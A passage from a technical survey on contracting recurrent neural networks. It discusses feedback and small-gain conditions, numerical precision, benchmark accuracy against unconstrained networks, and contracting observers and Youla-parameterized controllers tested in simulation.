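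Contraction can bound the distance between the model and the real system, but only if the model's prediction error is also bounded. If the one-step error along the real trajectory never exceeds δ in the contraction metric, and both start from the same state, the model stays within δ/(1 − α) of the real system, where α is the contraction factor per step. Revay and colleagues use a bound of this kind for state observers. The value of δ has to come from data or physical knowledge, and it must also hold for states that the recordings never reached.

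### When outputs return as inputs

In a feedback loop, copies in different states produce different inputs, so the guarantee no longer applies to them. Feedback has already turned a contracting neuron into a latch, and it can also make a contracting network diverge. The network

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t)

contracts at rate 0.5. If feedback sets u(t) = 0.8 x(t), the update becomes x(t+1) = 1.3 x(t), and a gap of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 18 steps. Such a loop arises whenever a controller acts on a machine whose sensors it reads.

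A small-gain condition restores the guarantee. Suppose the feedback is a function of the state with Lipschitz constant κ. One step then multiplies a gap by at most α + Lκ, so the loop contracts if

κ · L/(1 − α) < 1.

The left-hand side is the product of the gains around the loop, which is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the example. Halving the feedback to 0.4 x(t) lowers the product to 0.8, and the loop then contracts at rate 0.9. The condition is conservative because it does not depend on the sign of the feedback. The loop contracts for every feedback coefficient between −1.5 and 0.5, but the condition holds only for those between −0.5 and 0.5.

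Davydov and Bullo give a version for any number of contracting systems. Form a matrix with the rates αᵢ on its diagonal. In row i and column j, put the largest factor by which a change in the state of system j can move the next state of system i. Multiplying the list of current gaps by this matrix gives an upper bound on the next gaps, so the whole network contracts if every eigenvalue of the matrix has magnitude below 1. For two systems with coupling factors ℓ₁₂ and ℓ₂₁, this means

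ℓ₁₂ ℓ₂₁ < (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

If a controller contracts at rate 0.8 and the machine it controls at rate 0.9, the product of the couplings has to be below 0.02. Systems that contract slowly can therefore be coupled only weakly, unless the signs of the couplings are known to help, as in the coupling rule of Kozachkov and colleagues.

Lipschitz bounds lead to a similar condition, which is a practical reason for prescribing γ. If the machine has an incremental gain of 4, a controller with γ below 0.25 keeps the product of the two gains below 1, so the loop responds to outside disturbances with a finite gain. This doesn't work for an unstable machine, which has no finite gain.

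Revay and colleagues avoid this difficulty for linear machines by keeping the network's output from feeding back into its input. They start from a conventional stabilizing controller that runs a model of the machine, and give the network only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. The network's action affects the machine and the model equally, so it cancels out of this difference. The closed loop is then contracting for any contracting network. The cancellation requires an exact model. If the model is slightly wrong, part of the network's action returns to its input through the mismatch, and the gain around that loop matters again.

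### From the proof to the running program

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding acts as a small disturbance at each step, and contraction limits its total effect. If each step adds an error of at most r in the contraction metric, the computed state stays within r/(1 − α) of the exact one, where α is the contraction factor. This bound is 5r at α = 0.8 and 1,000r at α = 0.999.

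Rounding may prevent two computed copies of a contracting network from ever fully converging. In exact arithmetic, every copy of x(t+1) = 0.999 x(t) + 0.001 converges to 1. If the computer rounds each new state to 32-bit precision, a copy that starts 0.000029 below 1 never moves, because each update would change it by less than half the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

Rounding error can also exceed the effect that a certificate bounds. In the Mamba model whose timescales Humphries and Midgley kept between 0.001 and 0.1, the multiplier reaches about 1,100. For input changes of one millionth, the possible rounding error exceeded the certified change in the state for 49% of the scalar states in one block and 61% in the other. A bound for the program therefore needs an extra term for rounding.

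Low precision can remove contraction. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no numbers between about 0.996 and 1, so it rounds a recurrent weight of 0.999 to exactly 1. The network x(t+1) = 0.999 x(t) + u(t) then becomes a running sum in which past inputs never decay. Humphries and Midgley found that the slowest multipliers in the same model round to 1 in this format. In their other model, whose timescales have almost no lower limit, some multipliers can round to 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

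**Solvers that stop early.** The contraction proof for a general REN assumes that its solver finds the exact solution at each step. Consider the one-state REN

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t),  w(t) = max(0, −5 w(t) + 1.2 x(t) + u(t)).

This model passes the REN's matrix test and contracts at rate 0.7 when w is computed exactly. If a program instead starts from w = 0 and evaluates the right-hand side of the equation for w only once, the update for positive states and inputs becomes x(t+1) = 1.7 x(t) + u(t), and the state diverges.

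If the solver's error e never exceeds η in size, the tube applies with δ equal to the largest length of B₁e, measured in the metric, over all such errors. Two copies then approach each other only to within about twice the tube's radius. The solver's error can be much larger than the amount by which w fails to satisfy its equation. For w = max(0, 0.99w + b), a mismatch of 0.001 can mean an error of 0.1.

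Bullo and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a controller runs only a few iterations of an optimization algorithm before it acts. They treat the algorithm and the controlled system as interacting systems and use a small-gain condition to bound the number of iterations needed. The same analysis could apply to a REN whose solver starts each step from its previous answer. Acyclic RENs and R2DNs don't have this problem.

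Rounding can also erase the small margin ε in H = VVᵀ + εI, on which direct parameterizations rely. In a linear system with one state and V = [10, 0; −10, 0], the recurrent weight is 100/(100 + ε), which is below 1 for every positive ε. But if ε = 10⁻⁶, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 100 + ε to 100, and the weight becomes exactly 1. Training for long memory pushes V toward this kind of matrix.

Even in exact arithmetic, such a small ε guarantees only very slow contraction. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the gap in this example takes about 69 million steps to halve. Setting a maximum rate ᾱ, such as 0.99, is safer because the margin then grows in proportion to the entries of H.

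A careful user would also recheck the contraction inequality on the stored weights, after any conversion to lower precision. For a strict proof, the check should use interval arithmetic, which rounds the ends of each interval outward so that the interval still contains the exact value. Humphries and Midgley used a proof assistant to check the argument that bounds their model's state, but the program that computes their numerical bounds is not formally verified and does not round outward.

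## Accuracy of trained stable networks against unconstrained ones

A stability constraint lowers accuracy if it rules out the best weights for a task. It can also raise accuracy, because unconstrained recurrent networks are hard to train and may end up with worse weights than constrained ones. The net effect depends on the task, the training method and the constraint.

### Language, music and flight queries

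Miller and Hardt compared stable and unconstrained versions of a small tanh RNN and a small LSTM, each with one recurrent layer. The tasks were predicting the next word or character of English text, predicting the next notes in chorales by J. S. Bach, and labeling the words in a flight request (as a city or a day, for example).

For each task, settings such as layer width and learning rate were first tuned to make the unconstrained network as accurate as possible. A stable network was then trained with the same settings by moving its weights back into the stable set after every gradient step. This favours the unconstrained networks, because the stable ones might have done better with settings of their own.

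Stability required the RNN's recurrent weight matrix to have a spectral norm below 1. For the LSTM, it required an upper limit on the forget gate, which Miller and Hardt set at 0.64 by clipping the inputs to between −0.75 and 0.75 and the gate's biases to between −0.25 and 0.25, and by limiting the gate's weights. With that limit, their stability conditions restricted the row sums of the recurrent weights to 0.36 for the input and output gates, 0.091 for the candidate and 0.128 for the forget gate.

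| task | measure | RNN, unconstrained | RNN, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bach chorales | negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| flight queries (ATIS) | F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| next word (WikiText-2) | perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| next character (Penn Treebank) | bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

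The stable and unconstrained RNNs were about equally accurate. The stable RNN did slightly better on word-level language modeling, but this may be chance, since the table gives only one result per network. The stable and unconstrained LSTMs were equally accurate on music and close on flight queries, but the stable ones were clearly worse on language modeling.

A perplexity of 100 corresponds to guessing among 100 equally likely words, so the gap between 95.7 and 113.2 is about 0.24 bits per word. The stable LSTM kept roughly three fifths of the unconstrained LSTM's advantage over the unconstrained RNN. In character prediction it lost the whole advantage and needed half a bit more per character than the unconstrained LSTM. Miller and Hardt call both gaps small, which is hard to accept for the character-level gap.

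The ceiling of 0.64 may explain much of the loss. A cell that keeps at most 64% of its value per step has at most 1.2% left after ten steps, unless the hidden state helps renew it. The hidden state can't do this for long. Putting all the limits into the two-by-two gain matrix that Terzi and colleagues use for LSTMs gives a contraction rate of at most about 0.94, so in the long run the gap between two copies of the network halves at least every 11 steps. Over 100 characters, about the length of a sentence, the gap shrinks to roughly 0.2% of its size, though a network can have longer memory than this and still be contracting.

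### Stability measured on the data

Miller and Hardt reply that the performance gap on language is "illusory", because the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable on the data. They tested this using only inputs from the training set, searching by gradient ascent for the two states whose distance grew the most. Single steps could increase the distance, so they treated many successive steps as one map. By this measure, the character model was stable over about 80 steps and the word model over about 100.

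Two further results support this conclusion. The effect of an input on later losses also faded with distance in the unconstrained language models, though more slowly in the LSTMs than in the RNNs. When the networks' memory was cut off after k steps, accuracy on words and music stopped improving beyond a moderate k.

These results suggest that the accurate LSTMs did not rely on permanent memory. If so, the loss of accuracy would come from the conditions that Miller and Hardt imposed, which exclude many networks that forget, and not from contraction itself. Training may also have contributed to the forgetting, because gradients reached back only 35 words or 150 characters. The word model was therefore not directly trained to remember anything for 100 words.

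The argument does not provide a guarantee, because the search started from 20 random pairs of states near zero, in a network whose state has 2,048 numbers, and may have missed pairs that separate. Its result may also not hold for inputs unlike the training data. For example, the neuron x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)) contracts if every input is 3, since its slope then never exceeds 0.84 for states between −1 and 1. If the inputs drop to zero, its state keeps its sign indefinitely, so the neuron no longer contracts. Of the two word models, only the one with a perplexity of 113.2 is proven to remain stable under such changes.

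Measured and proven stability need separate checks, as *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) shows. The paper modifies a GRU by adding a strong pull of the state toward zero. It states that this keeps the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian at or below −2.5 for every state and input. Any negative value means that gaps between trajectories shrink. Over 26,888 time steps of validation data, the trained network's value averaged −2.18. Gaps did shrink on those data, but the average contradicts the stated bound. One possible reason is that the bound ignores how the gate and the candidate depend on the state.

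Instability can also be useful over short spans. When Miller and Hardt trained unconstrained networks on short stretches of music, a single step could enlarge the gap between two hidden states about 3.5 times, and the networks predicted unseen music better than stable ones did. With longer stretches, this factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

### The constraint and the difficulty of training

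In Miller and Hardt's experiments, limiting the spectral norm barely reduced the simple RNN's performance. But when Revay and Manchester applied the same limit to each layer of a two-layer ReLU network, training was much less successful on a simulated nonlinear system tuned to operate close to instability. Their own constraint, which lets the metric be trained along with the weights, did not hinder training compared with an unconstrained network of the same implicit form.

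The tasks probably explain the difference. Miller and Hardt's unconstrained RNNs already forgot quickly, so limiting their memory barely reduced their accuracy. A system near instability responds to each input for a long time, and a model of it needs weights close to the edge of the permitted set. The model's accuracy then depends on how much of the contracting set the constraint excludes.

Revay and Manchester also trained networks on recordings of nine people walking across a floor and up a flight of stairs. The networks predicted the joint angles of the left leg from the movements of the other limbs, as the controller of a powered prosthesis might. For the participant whose results they show in detail, the contracting implicit networks were more accurate than both the ordinary RNNs and those with a limited spectral norm. Some of the ordinary RNNs were unstable and had unbounded error.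 Across all participants, the implicit networks were more accurate than the spectral-norm networks in almost every case, and in every case with three layers.

Contraction may not be the main reason for this success. On the simulated system, the implicit form and better initial weights sped up training even without a stability constraint. The walking experiment did not include an unconstrained network with both, so it cannot separate their effect from the constraint's.

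Constraints also improved accuracy when Emami and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in a scrambled order. The unconstrained RNN was either unstable or needed a low learning rate. Limiting the spectral norm improved its accuracy, and using an orthogonal recurrent matrix improved it further. Removing a constraint allows more possible weights, which may include better ones, but training still has to find them.

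### Recurrent equilibrium networks on physical systems

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on two public benchmarks for modelling physical systems. In the first, a shaker on the wing of an F-16 fighter jet makes the aircraft vibrate on the ground, and a model has to predict the readings of three accelerometers. They trained on four recordings of 73,728 samples each and tested on three others made at different amplitudes. The second benchmark is a Wiener–Hammerstein system, in which a nonlinear function sits between two linear systems. Only its training data contain heavy noise.

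They gave all networks about the same number of trainable parameters.

| benchmark | parameters | RNN | LSTM | REN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 | about 118,000 | 340 neurons | 170 neurons | 75 states, 150 neurons |
| Wiener–Hammerstein | about 42,000 | 200 neurons | 100 neurons | 40 states, 100 neurons |

Counting parameters does not favour the REN, because its parameterization is redundant.

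Test error was the size of the output error relative to the size of the measured signal, so a model that always outputs zero has an error of 100%. With a loose Lipschitz bound or none, the RENs had slightly lower test errors than the LSTMs and needed a similar number of passes through the data. Guaranteed contraction therefore had no visible disadvantage compared with a standard network on these benchmarks.

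On the F-16 data, with no prescribed Lipschitz bound, the REN had an error of 16%, compared with 24% for its predecessor, the robust RNN. Revay and colleagues credit the REN's weights between neurons, which the robust RNN lacks. The two models were also trained differently, which may have contributed to the improvement.

Prescribing a Lipschitz bound γ did have a cost, as these test errors on the F-16 data show.

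| prescribed γ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acyclic REN | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| general REN | 30.3% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

For the acyclic REN, a bound of 100 adds only one percentage point to the error. Tightening the bound from 40 to 20 adds 5.6 points, and tightening it from 20 to 10 adds another 4.3.

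Some of this loss is probably unavoidable. An aircraft structure has resonances, frequencies at which it vibrates much more strongly than at others. If a real system amplifies a sine wave by a factor of 20 and the model's gain is bounded by 10, the model must miss at least half of the response to that wave. The F-16 data seem to require a high gain, since the acyclic REN without a prescribed bound had a measured sensitivity of 91. For small γ, the trained networks used most of the allowed gain, with measured sensitivities close to the bounds.

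The acyclic REN was slightly more accurate than the general one at every bound. Since the general family contains every acyclic REN, the difference must come from training or chance. Revay and colleagues do not consider it significant.

### The price of faster designs

Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs, which replace the REN's equilibrium layer with a feedforward network, with acyclic RENs that had a similar number of parameters. Both were contracting, with no prescribed Lipschitz bound. The tasks were the F-16 benchmark, estimating the state of a simulated reaction-diffusion system, and controlling a simulated linear system. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the errors.

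| task | REN, seconds per epoch | R2DN, seconds per epoch | REN, test result | R2DN, test result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 vibration | 85.0 | 16.8 | error 20.5% ± 0.22 | error 21.7% ± 0.33 |
| state estimation | 0.663 | 0.565 | error 9.19% ± 1.20 | error 8.81% ± 0.70 |
| feedback control | 5.66 | 0.564 | cost 1.27 ± 0.26 | cost 1.27 ± 0.47 |

The R2DN trained five times faster per epoch (one pass through the training data) on the F-16 data and ten times faster on the control task, where each update runs the network through many steps in sequence. For state estimation, the training loss used only single-step predictions, so there was little sequential computation to save.

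The estimation and control results are too close to show which design is more accurate. On the F-16 data, the R2DN's error was 1.2 points higher, more than three times either standard deviation, so the small loss of accuracy is probably real. For many applications, training five times as fast would justify that loss.

Barbara and colleagues say they used the same F-16 set-up as Revay and colleagues, but their RENs had an error of 20.5%, compared with 16.2% in the earlier work. Details of the implementation or training seem to have affected the error more than the choice between REN and R2DN.

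They also measured how computation grows with accuracy by training networks of increasing size to imitate a wavy function whose slope with respect to the state never exceeds about 0.9. Both families can only approximate this function. The RENs had between 20 and 200 neurons, and the R2DNs had six layers of between 8 and 96 neurons each. As accuracy improved, running and training times rose much faster for the RENs than for the R2DNs. This favours R2DNs for large models, although results for a function of one state and one input are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of states.

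Massai and colleagues tested the L2RU, the state-space model with a prescribed gain, on the Cascaded Tanks benchmark, in which water flows from an upper tank into a lower one and either can overflow. The benchmark has one recording for training and another for testing. They compared the dense version of the L2RU, which must run step by step, with the diagonal version.

| L2RU version | parameters | test error (root mean square) | training time |
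| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dense | 1,358 | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 83 seconds |
| diagonal | 1,385 | 0.430 ± 0.140 | 13 seconds |

The dense version would have ranked about 6th on the benchmark's public leaderboard and the diagonal one about 16th. These are good results for such small models, but the leaderboard entries differ in size, tuning and effort. According to the paper's abstract, L2RU performs better than existing state-space architectures, but the experiments compare only the two L2RU versions with each other. Training could also adjust the gain bound freely, so the ranking does not show how much accuracy would be lost if the bound were chosen in advance.

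### Vision models that settle on an answer

Some vision models process one image repeatedly and refine their state at each step. Standard training stores the state at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. If the state settles at a fixed point, the gradient can be computed from that point alone, as it is for a REN's equilibrium layer. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) found in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* that leading models of this kind did not settle, so they added a penalty to the training loss that encourages contraction near the fixed point.

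The penalty does not guarantee contraction. It applies only when the entries in a column of the Jacobian sum to more than 0.9, so a single neuron with a Jacobian of −2 incurs no penalty, even though it doubles small differences between states at every step.

The first task was to trace one dashed curve in an image among distracting curves. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true curves, with 1 for a perfect match. On curves of 14 dashes, a network with standard training scored 0.98 with or without the penalty. Fixed-point training scored at most 0.71 without the penalty and 0.95 with it, while using about half the memory of standard training.

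The memory saved allowed 80 processing steps, whereas standard training had room for only six. With 80 steps, the penalized network scored above 0.90 on curves of 14, 20 and 25 dashes, while the networks with six steps did poorly on the longer ones. This advantage comes from the extra steps that stability made possible, but the penalty also helped without them. Among networks trained only on the shortest curves, those with the penalty did better on the longer curves even when both kinds had six training steps.

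On a large set of photographs, where the model assigns every pixel to an object or to the background, most of the improvement over a standard feedforward model came from recurrence, and stability added little. The feedforward model scored 39.4 for quality, a recurrent version with standard training scored 41.5, and the penalized version with 20 steps scored 41.63.

Contraction suits these tasks because the network receives the image at every step. It has no earlier input to retain, and losing the influence of its starting state does no harm.

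### Tasks that need long memory

Most of the physical systems in these comparisons gradually forget their initial state, as contracting networks do. An aircraft's vibrations die out after the shaker stops, and the level in a draining tank depends less and less on its starting level. Contraction suits such systems, so a good score on them does not show how much accuracy it would lose on a task that needs lasting memory. It must lose accuracy on some of those tasks, since no contracting network can hold a bit indefinitely with a fixed readout margin.

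Average scores on language can hide a stable network's loss of long-range memory. If one prediction in 1,000 depends on something 500 words earlier, and a network without that memory has to guess between two options, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

Results on recognizing digits from scrambled pixels, a common test of long memory, are also inconclusive. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) reports 96.3% for a network that is only marginally stable, which means its dynamics can preserve old information instead of letting it decay. The single-layer LSTMs and GRUs in the same comparison scored lower. But the contracting modules of Kozachkov and colleagues had already reached 96.7% on this kind of task. An image has 784 pixels, and a network with a contraction rate of 0.999 can still retain 46% of an initial difference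 after that many steps, so slow forgetting is enough when the length is fixed and known in advance.

Orthogonal weights did best in the symbol-order task of Ribeiro and colleagues, but they do not always succeed. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks on copying ten symbols after a delay and on the adding problem, which requires adding two marked numbers from a long sequence. The standard and orthogonal RNNs failed even though their state size grew in proportion to the sequence length, whereas a network built to shift its contents by one place at each step solved the adding problem at lengths of 100 and 250.

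Like the delay lines described earlier, a shift register that discards its oldest entry is contracting, so contraction alone does not rule out tasks of this kind. The experiments suggest that structure and ease of training can matter more than whether the recurrent matrix preserves vector length.

None of the experiments above compared a trained REN, R2DN or L2RU with an unconstrained network on a task that needs lasting memory. For targets whose memory fades slowly, *The Cost of Long Memory* proves a lower bound on a stable model's average forecasting error. The bound depends on how slowly the target's memory fades and how far the model's contraction rate is below 1, so for some targets higher accuracy requires a rate closer to 1.

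Whether training finds the right decay rate depends heavily on how the model is initialized. Massai and colleagues trained the linear parts of the L2RU to imitate stable linear systems with increasingly long memory. The hardest targets had a decay factor of 0.995 per step. Initializing the models with similarly slow decay reduced the error for both versions, especially the dense one, whose response otherwise died out much too fast. The training sequences were only 64 steps long, and at a factor of 0.995 per step, 73% of the original signal remains after 64 steps, so the models had to extrapolate most of the decay from its beginning.

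## Observers and controllers tested in feedback loops

A controller often needs quantities that no sensor measures, such as velocity when only position is available. An observer is a program that estimates them. It runs alongside the machine and keeps updating its estimate of the machine's state from the control inputs and sensor readings. Its first estimate is a guess, so the effect of that guess on later estimates should fade.

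### Estimating a state from partial measurements

Write the machine as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) with measurement y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)), and the observer as x̂(t+1) = f_o(x̂(t), u(t), y(t)). Revay and colleagues prove that the estimate x̂ converges to the true state x if the observer contracts and is also correct, meaning that a perfect estimate stays perfect:

f_o(x, u, g(x, u)) = f(x, u).

Correctness makes the machine's own trajectory one of the observer's solutions, and contraction makes all of the observer's solutions converge to each other.

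For example, take a cart that moves at an unknown constant velocity, with p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t), and a sensor that reads only the position p. The cart doesn't contract, since two carts with different velocities drift apart for ever. But the observer

p̂(t+1) = p(t) + v̂(t),  v̂(t+1) = v̂(t) + 0.25 (p(t) − p̂(t))

contracts at any rate above 0.5, and it is correct. If it starts at the right position with a velocity error of 1, that error is 0.75 after two steps and 0.011 after ten.

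A conventional observer runs a model of the machine and adds a correction that vanishes when the predicted measurement is right. This makes the observer correct automatically, but its convergence can be difficult to prove. If f_o is a contracting network, all estimates converge to each other whatever the weights, and the remaining difficulty is making f_o correct. Training requires only sampled states and inputs, and a simulator to compute the measurement and next state for each sample. The simulator can be far too slow to run on the machine itself.

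A trained network will be only approximately correct. If its one-step error never exceeds ρ, Revay and colleagues show that eventually

|x̂(t) − x(t)| ≤ (2ρ/(1 − α)) · √(condition number of P),

where the condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. With ρ = 0.01, α = 0.95 and a condition number of 4, the bound is 0.8, or 80 times the one-step error. In their proof α is the factor by which the squared distance shrinks. If the distance itself shrinks by 0.95 per step, the tube argument gives half as much, 0.4.

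A small average training error doesn't establish ρ, and ρ compares the observer with the simulator, not the real machine. Contraction is a property of the network, so it still holds on the real machine, but any gap between the simulator's next state and the machine's adds to ρ, as does the effect of sensor noise.

Revay and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a reaction-diffusion equation of a kind used to model combustion. The state is a profile along a line, and the observer receives a measurement of its midpoint and the value imposed at both ends. They divided the line into 51 points, simulated 100,000 steps with randomly drifting end values, and trained an acyclic REN with 51 states and 200 neurons to predict the next profile. For the test, the true profile started at 1 everywhere and the estimate at 0. The estimation error quickly decayed to zero, whereas a plain simulation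 started from 0 never converged to the true profile. They think this suggests that the system itself is not contracting.

However, under the equation as printed, two solutions with the same boundary values should converge without any measurement. Diffusion shrinks the difference between them at a rate of at least π² ≈ 9.9 per unit of time, and the reaction term can enlarge it at a rate of at most 0.125. The simulation may have used other constants or stopped early. Either way, the REN tracked the system it was trained on, but it is unclear how much the sensor contributed.

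### A contracting GRU on robot data

In that design, the network's state is the estimate. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* studies the more common design, in which the network has an abstract state z and a separate decoder turns z into an estimate. The network obeys dz/dt = κ g(z, o), where o is the observation and κ is a gain that speeds up the network's dynamics.

The theory assumes that the physical system is deterministic and stays in a bounded region. If g contracts and κ is large enough, z converges to a function T(x) of the physical state. The decoder can recover x only if T sends different physical states to different network states. Convergence doesn't guarantee this, since a network whose state didn't depend on its input could also converge. The paper proves that T does this for large κ if the observation and its first ℓ time derivatives determine x, the network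 has at least ℓ + 1 states per observed quantity, and a rank condition holds, as it does for almost all linear networks.

The derivatives come from differences in how far the filters lag behind the sensor. For example, suppose the sensor reads a position p that grows at constant velocity v, and the network consists of two filters, dz₁/dt = κ(p − z₁) and dz₂/dt = κ(p − 2z₂). The filters settle to z₁ = p − v/κ and z₂ = p/2 − v/(4κ), so the decoder recovers the velocity as v = 2κ(2z₂ − z₁).

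Increasing the factor κ in this decoder makes the starting error decay faster, like κ^ℓ e^(−κt), but it also raises the bound on the error from persistent sensor noise, which grows like κ^ℓ. With ℓ = 3, doubling κ multiplies the noise bound by eight. The decoder size that suffices grows even faster, roughly like κ^(ℓm) for a network with m states. In simulations of an oscillator with an unknown parameter (ℓ = 3), the error at every decoder width fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose.

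The real data came from a service robot that covered 27 km in four buildings. Wheel encoders and inertial sensors measure the robot's motion, but errors accumulate as their readings are added up. The networks learned to correct each reading using positions from a laser-based system that was available only during training. Both the standard GRU and the contracting GRU were much more accurate than the raw readings. The contracting GRU was the more accurate of the two, and its results varied less over five training runs.

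This supports contraction as a useful constraint on training, but the theorems don't certify the trained network. They prove that suitable weights exist for a large enough κ, whereas the robot experiments fixed κ = 1. The robot's position is also computed outside the contracting network, as a running sum of the corrected readings, so a constant error of 1 mm per step adds up to a metre after 1,000 steps.

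The standard GRU also learned to forget its initial state. In 20 trials, copies given the same inputs converged from different starting states. The paper suggests that contraction emerges in well-trained sequence models generally, but a single task that doesn't reward permanent memory is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The theory needs no model of the robot, so the bound contains the decoder's approximation error and the sensor noise instead of the usual model error.

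### Acting on an estimate

For linear systems, the classical separation principle allows an engineer to design a controller that would stabilize a machine given its full state, separately design an observer that estimates the state, and then feed the estimate to the controller. Nonlinear systems have no general equivalent, but Gokhale and colleagues prove a separation principle for contracting designs in continuous time and note that an analogous result holds in discrete time.

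The machine obeys dx/dt = F(x, u), and the controller is u = K(x). They assume that

- the machine contracts at rate c_K when the controller receives the true state;
- K is Lipschitz, and F is Lipschitz in u, with constants ℓ_K and ℓ_u;
- the observer is correct;
- the observer contracts at rate c_O, whatever its inputs.

Then the machine settles at its resting state x* from any start, even if the controller receives only the estimate ξ. The estimation error shrinks like e^(−c_O t), because the true state and the estimate are both solutions of the observer under the same inputs. To the controlled machine, that error is a disturbance that dies away:

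|x(t) − x*| ≤ e^(−c_K t) |x(0) − x*| + ℓ_u ℓ_K |ξ(0) − x(0)| · (e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O).

With c_K = 1, c_O = 2, ℓ_u ℓ_K = 10 and an initial estimation error of 1, a machine that starts at rest may move up to 2.5 away before it returns. Raising c_O to 10 lowers this to about 0.8. The machine can be unstable without control, so the usual theorems on connecting contracting systems do not apply. The complete loop need not contract.

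The basic theorem assumes that the observer's equations describe the machine exactly. To account for model error, Gokhale and colleagues give the machine a parameter θ and let the controller and observer use an estimate of it. The state then ends up within a distance of x* that is proportional to the parameter error, provided that the effect of a wrong parameter on the observer is bounded over all states. In dx/dt = θx + u, this effect grows with x, so the result doesn't apply unless something else keeps the state bounded.

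### The Youla parameterization

A stabilizing controller is rarely the best one for a given task, and training it further can make the loop unstable. The Youla parameterization, introduced earlier, avoids this when the plant (the machine being controlled) is linear and known. A second system, Q, receives only the innovation (the measured output minus the predicted one) and adds its output to the original controller's.

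The plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t) is unstable without control. Here w is an unknown disturbance, and a sensor measures x. The controller u = −0.7x reduces the factor 1.2 to 0.5. The model predicts 1.2 x(t) + u(t), so the innovation is exactly w(t), whatever Q adds to u. The loop is therefore stable for every stable Q, however large its gain.

Conversely, any other stabilizing controller can be written in this form. To find its Q, one connects the controller to the model instead of the plant and drives the pair with the innovations. The pair is stable because the controller stabilizes the model, and Q outputs the controller's control signal minus that of the original controller. For instance, u = −x corresponds to the stable system q(t+1) = 0.2 q(t) + w(t) with output −0.3q.

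The classical theorem, from the 1970s, covers linear Q. Barbara and colleagues extended it to nonlinear systems and restate the result in *React to Surprises*. For a linear plant, a contracting and Lipschitz Q always gives a contracting and Lipschitz loop, and every controller that achieves such a loop can be written with such a Q. If Q is a REN, the loop therefore stays stable at every weight setting that gradient descent visits.

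Revay and colleagues tested a controller on a simulated linear plant, where it had to reject sudden disturbances while keeping the control signal between −5 and 5. They drew a random contracting REN with 50 states and 500 neurons and trained only its output weights, which is a convex problem. The resulting nonlinear controller responded strongly to small disturbances, quickly driving the output to zero, but responded less than proportionally to large ones to stay within the limit. A linear controller must respond in proportion, so its response to small disturbances was too weak. Stability is guaranteed for any disturbance, but the control limit is not, because the optimization enforced it only on the training signals.

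The stability guarantee depends on an accurate model. If the true factor in the example is 1.3 and the model still uses 1.2, the innovation becomes 0.1 x(t) + w(t), so Q's output now affects its own input. If Q multiplies the innovation by a constant q, the loop is stable only for q between −10 and 4. Requiring Q to have a Lipschitz bound below 4 restores the guarantee, by the small-gain condition.

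### Nonlinear plants and the Youla-REN

For nonlinear plants, Barbara and colleagues assume that the original controller makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, and that the observer is contracting, Lipschitz and correct. If the sensors measure the full state, the result for linear plants also holds, because the innovation is again the last disturbance.

Contraction can fail when an observer sits between the plant and Q. One counterexample is the plant x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), with an observer that runs the same equation without w and ignores the measurement. Q computes u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0) from the innovation e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the observer's estimate of x. With w = 2 at every step, x settles near −1.44 if x starts at 0 and x̂ at −1. If x starts at −1 and x̂ at 0, x cycles forever through roughly 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. This happens because of the absolute value. In a linear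 plant, u would cancel out of the innovation, but here 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂| still depends on u.

The states still stay bounded. The plant and the observer are two copies of one contracting system whose inputs differ only by w, so the innovation can't exceed 4 in the long run, for any Q. Barbara and colleagues prove this weaker property in general. Runs with the same known inputs end up within a distance of each other proportional to the size of the unknown disturbance, and they converge if there are no disturbances.

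They then trained a Youla-REN, which uses a REN as Q, on three simulated tasks. The first rewarded only low control effort. If stability is ignored, the best policy is to do nothing, which lets the plant's state diverge. The Youla-REN substantially reduced control effort and still kept the plant stable.

The second task was a classic linear problem in which the best controller lies very close to the unstable ones. The baseline was a residual policy, which feeds the same kind of network raw measurements instead of innovations. Some residual policies became unstable during training, and none approached the best possible cost. Two of them beat the original controller over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer ones, which shows that a finite test alone cannot guarantee stability. The Youla-REN came close to the best possible cost and stayed stable.

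The third task included model error. A cart had to balance a pole with a mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, while the observer's model used 0.2 kg. Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain condition to limit the Lipschitz bound of Q, with a filter that permits more gain at some frequencies than at others. Over the whole range, the resulting controller performed almost as well as a standard optimal controller given the true mass. A residual policy with an LSTM performed well for most masses but became unstable for the lightest poles.

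They also gave a residual REN a small-gain guarantee, and it performed far worse than the Youla version. The control signal affects the raw measurement much more strongly than the innovation, so the same condition permits the residual network much less gain. Under the published settings, the Youla version could use more than 200 times as much gain at every frequency. Much of its benefit therefore comes from where the network sits in the loop. The guarantee covers a real plant only if the plant's deviation from the model stays within the gain assumed in the design. All of these tests were simulations.

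### Agile flight

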